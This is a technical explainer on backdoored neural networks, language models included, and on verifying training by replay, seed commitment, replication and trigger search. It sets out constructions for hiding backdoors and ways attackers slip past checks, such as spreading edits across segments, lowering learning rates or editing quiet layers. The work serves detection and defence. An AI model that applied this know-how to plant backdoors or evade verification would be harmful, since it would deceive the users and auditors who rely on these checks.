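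Hiding a backdoor from one kind of measurement can make it easier to find with another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tested language models with a backdoor that made them mention whales. In one version, the researchers rearranged and rescaled the network's hidden units without changing any of its answers. The weight differences then looked like noise to the methods that read them, which no longer found the backdoor. But the model mentioned whales in at least 95% of its answers to triggered prompts, and methods that compared the two models' internal activity or answers found the whale-related words as easily as before. Rearranging the units would also make the file fail an ordinary replay check, because moving whole blocks of weights to new positions creates a far larger reproduction error than the backdoor itself.

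## Is there a proof that a backdoor can be indistinguishable from honest randomness?

Such a proof exists for some simple networks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor in a network's random initial weights that no efficient test of the weights and training data will find. But the proof covers random values that the trainer draws deliberately, whereas training noise comes from rounding during the calculation.

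In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the classifier on held-out applications and inspect the finished model.

### What "indistinguishable" means

Total variation distance measures the best that any test could do, however long it ran. Goldwasser and colleagues mostly use a weaker standard called computational indistinguishability, which considers only efficient tests. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. The advantage of a test A, which outputs 1 when it flags a model, is

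|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

Backdoored and honest models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage in telling them apart, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. For example, an advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. At n = 100 it is about 10⁻³⁰, while 1/n² is 10⁻⁴.

A slow test may detect a backdoor that no efficient test can. If the backdoor depends on a secret key with 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, a verifier could try them all, but this would take about 40 billion years at a trillion keys per second.

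### Observers who can only query the model

The first theorem applies to any classifier and covers observers who can choose inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. It uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a private key can sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wrote into the message. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. An observer who cannot forge a signature will never see a difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

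Reading the weights does not help an observer find an input on which the two models differ. Seeing other triggered inputs does not help either, because each signature fits only one message. But an observer can tell from the weights that a backdoor exists, since the network contains extra parts that check signatures. A verifier who repeated the declared training would get a network without those parts.

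### Observers who can see every weight

The second theorem covers observers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the first layer's weights from a bell curve and never changes them. For an input x, hidden neuron i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is the neuron's list of random weights, gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by those weights, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights, and the sign of the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs determines the answer.

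To add a backdoor, the attacker chooses a secret list of numbers s, which serves as the trigger, and draws the weights so that gᵢ·s is always very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 3.5. Adding s to an input then reverses the sign of every neuron's output. For instance, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the neuron outputs cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, adding s raises the 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes −0.81. The weighted sum changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer unless the sum was almost zero, which is rare.

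Anyone who knows s can find the backdoor by calculating gᵢ·s for each neuron. The weight lists lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If s has a length of 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the weights have a standard deviation of about 1 in that direction. In other directions, the weights look like ordinary Gaussian draws.

Telling the pancakes from an ordinary Gaussian is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev and colleagues showed in 2021 that an efficient solution would let a quantum computer solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers assume these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on that assumption.

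The weights and training data don't help detect the backdoor, because every step after the random draw is honest. Anyone can carry out those steps, so they can't reveal more about the secret than the draw itself does. Suppose someone had an efficient detector for these backdoors. Given weight lists that might be either Gaussian or pancakes, they could use the lists as a first layer, train the output weights honestly and run the detector on the result. The detector's output would show which kind of lists they had, and so solve the lattice problem.

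The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, but it does not show how large a network must be in practice for the guarantee to hold. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. If the trigger changes about 55 of them, the square root of the total, the hidden pattern also involves only about 55 dimensions, which may be too few to be secure. The trigger is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees the same input with and without it can subtract one version from the other.

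The backdoor may also give the attacker little extra power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the secret can efficiently outperform the attacker at finding small input changes that alter the answer, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The network gives a positive answer if the neurons' average output exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the first-layer weights with extra variance in a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average output and can turn a negative answer positive, but not the reverse.

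Detecting the extra variance is the sparse PCA problem (PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most). It is assumed to be hard because another problem, planted clique, is assumed to be hard. The task in planted clique is to tell whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random graph, when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

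Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof that the ReLU backdoor works, and their formula suggests that much of its effect comes from the trigger making the input longer, not from the altered weights. For an input of length 1, a trigger of length 2, and twice the usual variance in the secret direction, the trigger raises the average output of the backdoored network from about 0.40 to 1.20. The same trigger raises the average output of an honest network to 0.89.

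### What the seeds reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues state that their second theorem holds even if the trainer reveals the randomness. By this they mean the random numbers themselves, which are already visible as the first layer's weights. A seed gives the verifier more information. It is a short number from which a fixed program, the random number generator, calculates all the random numbers, so a verifier who has the seed can run the generator and compare the result with the released first layer.

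In a random-feature network, training never changes the random layer, so the honest error should be zero or close to it. Replacing the layer with a separately drawn one, backdoored or not, would produce an error of about 1.41 times the layer's l2 norm, which is too large to pass as rounding error.

An attacker would have essentially no chance of finding a seed that happens to produce a backdoored layer if, for example, the layer has 1,000 neurons and each value of gᵢ·s must lie within 0.05 of a half-integer. For a given s, each neuron has about a one-in-ten chance of meeting this condition, so the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. There are only about 10¹⁹ seeds of 64 bits, so even with 10²⁵⁰ possible triggers, the attacker would have only about 10²⁶⁹ combinations to try.

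This calculation assumes that the generator behaves like a truly random source, so the attacker must not have designed it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a possible backdoor that researchers discovered in Dual EC DRBG, a generator in a US government standard.

A trainer can commit to a seed by publishing its hash before training. This prevents the trainer from replacing the seed after seeing the finished model, but the trainer can still try many seeds before committing. To prevent that, the verifier can choose a second random number after the trainer commits, and the two sides can combine the numbers to make the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it was sampled correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together. They warn that proving the whole training run correct would take much more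 work than the training itself. The approach is also harder to apply when the client relies on the trainer to choose the training method.

Committing to a seed does not reduce training noise. An attacker who edits the finished weights does not need to change the seed, and can still make changes that fall within the tolerance.

### Later constructions

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks in July 2026, and their guarantee holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n whole-number inputs into m values, with m much smaller than n. The trainer can train the later layers as usual, as long as they roughly preserve distances.

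The attacker has a secret list of numbers z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output. They could use this to make one input pass for another, but it does not force the model to give a chosen label, so it is not quite a backdoor in the usual sense. In a small test on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues altered an image of an ankle boot. The network's internal representation of the original image was much closer to that of the altered image than to that of another boot.

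They prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this distance is about 0.1, so even the best possible test would flag backdoored models at most about ten percentage points more often than honest ones. The attacker's advantage in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

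This guarantee is possible because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Finding such a pair is believed to be infeasible, but the attacker already knows one, having built the first layer around it. This agrees with the Gaussian analysis of training noise, where noise is a plausible explanation for a backdoor only if honest runs sometimes contain it. Again, the attacker tampers only with the random draw, so a verifier could expose the tampering by regenerating the first layer from a trusted seed.

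*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to larger models with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the technique is far too slow to use in practice and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore does not cover models trained in the ordinary way.

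Other researchers have begun to put the theory into practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the Fourier-feature construction, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* adapts the approach to modern image classifiers. The second paper's claim that its backdoors are undetectable in trained networks is a conjecture. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which does not yet exist.

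### Could a proof cover training noise?

Choudhary and colleagues avoid the need for such a description by adding Gaussian noise themselves. Their proof holds even if the observer knows the original weights. Subtracting those weights leaves either pure noise or noise with extra variance in a secret direction, and telling the two apart is again the sparse PCA problem. This is the closest published theorem to a replay, where the verifier also subtracts one set of weights from another. If training noise were Gaussian, independent and equally large for every weight in a layer, the same argument could apply to it.

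Real training noise is unlikely to be that simple, because it is correlated across weights. A proof would need a model of these correlations and evidence that finding a backdoor among them is hard. The noise also has to be large enough to hide a working backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues could choose how much noise to add, but an attacker facing a one-step replay has only the small amount that training produces.

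The backdoors they tested are also much stronger than the theorem appears to allow. Let θ be the variance of the backdoor's contribution in the secret direction, divided by the variance of the noise in each weight. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with

k√(ln d / t)

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of them involved in the secret direction, and t is the number of altered neurons. For their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the expression equals about 17. They report values of θ/k of at least 419 for this type of network, so θ was at least 9,200.

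In each altered neuron, the noise has an average squared length of 512 in the same units, compared with at least 9,200 for the backdoor. The backdoor is therefore more than four times as long as the noise meant to hide it. A verifier with the original weights could easily find the backdoor using ordinary PCA.

Measuring accuracy is also an efficient test that would often distinguish the backdoored models from those with only noise added. Noise alone left ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged, so the backdoor caused the whole loss of 8.5 points. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because θ/k does not rise systematically with d. That may be true as networks grow without limit, but it provides no guarantee for the networks they tested.

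### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users can try to disable a backdoor even if they cannot tell whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method called smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. If the difference between two inputs is small compared with the noise, their averages are nearly the same whatever the model's weights, so a small trigger has little effect.

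The user must know roughly how large the trigger could be, because an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes ordinary answers less accurate. The guarantee that accuracy stays high also assumes that the correct answers change smoothly with the input.

Further training is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that ordinary gradient-based training never changes it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. A slight change to a single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. A replay would expose the extra copies. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors hidden in the random draw can also survive further training.

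Choudhary and colleagues tried to remove their own backdoors by fine-tuning the models on a small set of clean images. After 20 passes, the attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but stayed above 99% for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy often recovered after a single pass, so a user could easily think the model was safe while the backdoor still worked. They recommend more research on removing backdoors without first detecting them, and cite a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, as a theoretical starting point.

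A verifier who has repeated the whole training run can use the new weights instead of the released ones. This removes any backdoor that someone added after training, even one too small for the replay to reveal. If the backdoor is in the random draw, the verifier must also draw new random numbers, because reusing the trainer's would reproduce it. Retraining with new numbers takes little compute in a random-feature network, where only the output layer needs training, but a large language model requires another full training run.

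## Which checks leave the least room for a hidden backdoor?

Exactly repeating the training leaves the least room for a hidden backdoor, because it removes the noise that could hide one. The verifier can also use its own weights instead of the released ones, which makes comparing the two unnecessary. Repeating the training takes a lot of computing, so many verifiers will have to combine less demanding checks that miss different backdoors.

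| Check | What it rules out | What the verifier needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter segments | Edits larger than the noise of a few steps | Frequent checkpoints | The verifier skips the altered segment, or the edit is smaller still |
| Thresholds for each layer and stage | Edits that stand out where noise is low | Many honest replays | Too few replays, or a deliberately noisy set-up |
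| Higher precision | Edits larger than the reduced noise | A trainer who uses the same precision | Training amplifies the remaining differences |
| Exact replay | Any undeclared edit in a replayed step | All data, code and seeds, and sometimes rounding records | The edit is in a step that nobody replays |
| Independent replication | Backdoors that change a model more than honest variation does | Several providers, enough of them honest | Providers collude |
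| Using the reproduced weights | Any edit outside the declared training that the verifier repeats | A trusted starting point and the computing power to train from it | The starting point already has a backdoor |

### Shorter segments and tighter thresholds

Shorter segments give noise less time to build up. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the error between recomputed and recorded weights grew with the number of training steps in a block and with the number of layers. However, shorter segments require more storage. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that saving GPT-2's weights takes 2.78 GB per step. At that rate, saving every step of Choi and colleagues' 18,000-step run would take about 50 terabytes. A verifier can save space by asking for frequent checkpoints only near the end of training, where an edit to the finished weights has to appear. An attacker could make the edit earlier, but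 it would then have to survive the remaining training.

If a check uses a single tolerance for the whole network, an edit in a quiet layer can go undetected because other layers are noisier. Suppose one layer has noise of length 1 and 99 others have noise of length 0.01 each. The total Euclidean length is about 1.005, and a tolerance 10% higher is about 1.105. An edit of length 0.4 in one of the quiet layers raises the total to about 1.08 and passes, although it is 40 times that layer's own noise. A separate tolerance for each layer would reject it.

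Noise differs between types of layer. Srivastava and colleagues found signs that convolutions, which involve many matrix products, diverge more between GPUs than normalisation layers do. But separate thresholds require more calibration. With 100 thresholds, each needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% to keep the overall rate near 1%, and estimating a rate that low takes many honest replays.

The verifier should also measure the noise at each stage of training, using the declared learning rate. Choi and colleagues warn that a trainer could temporarily train below the declared rate to shrink a suspicious change in the weights.

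### The chance of checking the right block

A verifier who samples blocks may never look at the altered one. If the attacker alters k blocks and the verifier checks a random fraction p of all blocks, the chance of checking at least one altered block is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Trusting What You Cannot See* applies this to its own system, AFTUNE, and to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. An attacker who alters 10% of the parameters in one training step changes about 3.2 layers. With four layers to a block, the changes fit into one block, and a verifier who checks half the blocks has a 50.0% chance of selecting it. With two layers to a block, the changes take up two blocks, and the chance of selecting at least one of them rises to 74.9%, close to the 75% that the formula gives.

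Recording smaller blocks slows training more and takes more space. Blocks of two layers and four steps slowed this model's training by 36% and took 201 GB for 2,048 training examples, while blocks of four layers and eight steps slowed it by 21% and took 146 GB.

A diffuse perturbation that changes every layer in one step would alter all eight four-layer blocks. A verifier who checked half the blocks would select at least one altered block over 99% of the time. However, the formula assumes that the verifier recognises any altered block it checks. If the comparison catches the edit only 19% of the time, as the total-size test did in the earlier example of 10 million weights, a 50% chance of selecting the altered block gives less than a 10% chance of detection.

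The verifier can check every block in the final step and sample blocks from the other steps. The trainer should have to submit a hash of every block before the verifier chooses which ones to sample. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends starting the audit after training ends, because earlier checks could reveal the verifier's sampling habits.

### Adding up the differences

An attacker could spread a backdoor over many segments, adding so little to each that every segment passes. Testing the segments together may still reveal it. At the end of each segment, the verifier subtracts its own weights from the claimed ones to get the residuals. It then adds up the residuals across segments, keeping their signs.

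Suppose the noise in one weight has a standard deviation of 1 unit per segment, and the attacker adds 0.05 units each time. No test of a single segment would detect this. Over 10,000 segments, the attacker's additions sum to 500 units. Independent noise partly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only 100 units (√10,000 × 1). The expected total is therefore five standard deviations from zero. Adding up the absolute values of the residuals would not work, because the noise could not cancel.

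The same calculation applies to a bias spread over many weights, even though the verifier doesn't know its direction. In a network of 10 million weights, a bias with a standardised size of 2 per segment raises a segment's sum of squared standardised residuals by 4, while that sum has a standard deviation of about 4,470. If the residuals from 10,000 segments are added together before squaring, the bias has a standardised size of 200 and raises the sum of squares by 40,000, or about nine standard deviations.

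Spreading the backdoor still helps the attacker. A backdoor with a standardised size of 200 would be obvious if it were confined to one segment. If the attacker divides it evenly among 10,000 segments, its size in the summed residuals is 200 / 100 = 2, far too small for this test to detect.

Training can damp or amplify both the bias and the noise. If it removes a tenth of any shift in each segment, a constant push moves the weights by only about ten times its size, while the residuals still add up to 10,000 times the push. This favours the verifier. If training instead amplifies a shift by 1% per segment, one early push grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 segments but barely changes the sum of the residuals. To use this, the attacker would have to predict how training will amplify the push.

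Two types of machine can also differ in a consistent direction when the trainer is honest. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The verifier therefore needs honest replays on the same pair of machine types to measure any constant bias before blaming the trainer. The test also requires many replays, because the bias grows only tenfold relative to the noise over 100 segments, compared with a hundredfold over 10,000. No published replay check appears to use this test.

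### Higher precision and exact replay

Higher precision reduces the noise, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that 32-bit calculations still gave different raw scores on three types of GPU. The differences were usually too small to change which words the language model chose, but such differences can grow during training.

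In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and auditor both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's result to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so both get the same 32-bit value.

Occasionally, though, the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint. If results were rounded to whole numbers, 1.4999 would become 1 and 1.5001 would become 2. The tiny difference would grow to a full rounding step and affect the rest of training. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded without correcting such cases, models trained on different GPUs still diverged.

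In the full method, the trainer therefore records which way it rounded each result near a midpoint, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer marks all other results so that the auditor rounds them independently. Otherwise, if the trainer got 1.9999 and the auditor got 2.0001, the auditor would copy the trainer's decision to round up and get 3, even though both numbers round to 2.

The method was tested by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10, and by fine-tuning a GPT-2 with 117 million weights on Shakespeare. For every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, the trainer and auditor ended with identical 32-bit weights. With the method, the trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

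After compression, the rounding records took at least 91 MB per step for ResNet-50, which would come to about 7 terabytes over the full run of 78,000 steps. The auditor needed very few of them, correcting only about 25 values per step.

Identical weights also make it easy to find where two runs diverge. Each side hashes its checkpoints and combines the hashes in a tree, whose top hash changes if any checkpoint does. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree, halving the search each time, until they find the first checkpoint that differs. For 78,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons. A third party can then settle the dispute by repeating only the step before that checkpoint.

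The rounding records give a dishonest trainer some freedom, because the trainer can choose which way to round in borderline cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these cases are too few to offer much choice and that the trainer cannot use them to add an arbitrary backdoor. But 25 cases per training step add up to almost 2 million over the ResNet-50 run. Each choice changes one intermediate value by a single rounding step, and its effect on a backdoor thousands of training steps later would be very hard to predict. Still, nobody has shown that adding a backdoor this way is impossible, and Srivastava and colleagues call for more research.

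An auditor can limit this freedom by accepting a recorded direction only if its own 64-bit result is also near the midpoint, and by checking for an unusually high number of corrections. Coarser rounding may remove the need for records. When Srivastava and colleagues kept five or six fewer bits, neither model needed any corrections, but training took longer.

### Exact replay at larger scale

Later systems make the calculation itself identical on different machines. The method in *Verde* (2025) fixes the order of operations, but it worked only when each side used a single GPU. It also added about 300% to the training time of DistilBERT, a small language model, on some set-ups.

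Donaghy and colleagues extended this approach to Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that they trained on a cluster. They fixed the order of additions within and between GPUs, and they calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. An auditor can replay any step on one ordinary computer and check that it matches bit for bit, even if the processor differs in type from the trainer's. Repeating the whole run on one such computer is impractical, so the system lets many auditors certify different steps.

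*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that achieving this exactness with the Open-1B approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. A verifier with the same hardware and set-up as the trainer can repeat runs with much less overhead. The paper cites 2% for Megatron Core, a training library that gives identical results only when the hardware and set-up match.

Rhyner and colleagues' own method makes the order of additions irrelevant. It uses the MXFP4 format, which stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale. The products in a sum are then whole multiples of one small unit. If their absolute sizes add up to less than 2²⁴ units, a 32-bit total can hold every partial sum without rounding. In a 200-step test, 99.2% of matrix-product results met this condition. The system calculates the rest with a slower, exact method.

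These 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion weights, gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. In speed tests on AMD GPUs with three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, requiring exact results made each step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer at the larger input sizes. Training was still up to 1.24 times as fast as in a standard 16-bit format. The evidence covers only a short stretch of training, but it suggests that exact replay could become practical for models that developers already plan to train in 4-bit formats.

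### Replicating the training on several servers

A client without the computing power to repeat the training can pay several providers to do it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. One provider trains the whole model, and for some segments of the training, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers. The client then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Models from honest providers should all be similar distances apart, so the client looks for the tightest cluster of distances and tests whether each provider's model fits it.

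In each of 15 experiments, eight of the 16 servers were honest, and the other eight each added a different backdoor. The method flagged all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The error occurred early in training, when honest results vary most.

The result depended on how the client measured the distance between models. When malicious servers lowered their learning rate, their models stayed close to the starting weights, and weight distance no longer reliably distinguished them from honest models. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues therefore preferred Zest, which compares how models behave. Zest hides different parts of a set of reference images and estimates how much each part affects each model's output. Even attackers who trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean model on these images failed to get close enough to it to pass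 the check.

The attackers in these experiments trained their backdoors on triggered examples. None shaped a small edit to resemble training noise, which would have been harder for the client to detect. But the servers also used different random seeds, which made the client's task harder because honest models varied more than they would in an ordinary replay. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia, Wyllie and colleagues know of no comparable measure for models that generate text.

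Replication fails if enough malicious providers collude, because their matching models can form the tightest cluster. The method needed about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy. Using it throughout training also takes a lot of computing, since replicating just five of 200 passes through the data on 15 extra servers adds the equivalent of 75 passes. If an attacker adds a backdoor in a single step, that step has only a 2.5% chance of falling within the five replicated passes.

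### Using the reproduced weights

Replacing the released weights with reproduced ones removes any edit to the released file. The verifier then doesn't need to set a tolerance for differences between the two sets of weights, and can skip the comparison or use it only to find out whether the trainer cheated. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues point out that replication also produces the trained model the client wanted.

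The protection depends on where the repeated training starts. If the verifier repeats only the last segment, it starts from the trainer's checkpoint, which may already contain a backdoor. Repeating a whole fine-tuning run from a trusted base model avoids this and takes much less computation than repeating the original training. Otherwise, the verifier must rely on the repeated steps to erase any earlier backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in ResNet-20 when the attacker adds the backdoor only at the very start of training, but an attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training.

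An inexact replay produces a slightly different model. The reruns by Chang and colleagues complied with different harmful requests, so safety tests of the released model may not apply to its replacement, and someone has to repeat them. Users also have to trust the verifier, who could add a backdoor. Exact replay avoids both problems because anyone can confirm that the new weights match the declared training.

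### What repeating the training cannot reveal

Even an exact replay of training reproduces any backdoor that comes from the declared recipe. Donaghy and colleagues argue for exact replay partly because a few poisoned examples can add a backdoor, but replay exposes those examples only if the trainer left them out of the published data.

Reordering clean training examples can also add a backdoor, as in an attack cited by Jia, Wyllie and colleagues. Choi and colleagues make this harder by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number chosen by the trainer. Changing one bit of one example then gives different starting weights and a different data order. A trainer can still search for a seed that suits the attack by trying about 4 billion values of the number or making harmless changes to the data. The verifier can prevent this by also contributing to the seed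 after the trainer has committed to the number and the data.

Changes after verification need separate checks. A hash shows whether someone has replaced the file, but it doesn't detect bit flips in a copy of the model that is already running. For models that users reach only through a provider, AFTUNE also records values inside the network for each answer, so a verifier can recompute part of the answer with the weights it has checked. This can reveal a substituted model if the tolerance is tight enough.

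### Searching for triggers and further training

Trigger searches can find some backdoors that come from the declared recipe. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes a model assign any image to that class, and it treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues found that the tool missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker simply set the learning rate for triggered examples to 1% of the rate for clean ones.

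Khilar's 2026 method of finding triggers in the weights did better on language models, but it also has a known weakness. Finding a trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor because the verifier can test it directly, but a failed search is only weak evidence against a backdoor designed to avoid that search.

Further fine-tuning on clean data is no more reliable, since it removed only some of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors in 2026. *Trusting What You Cannot See* also cites P-Trojan, a 2025 attack on language models whose backdoors persist through continued fine-tuning. A user who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.
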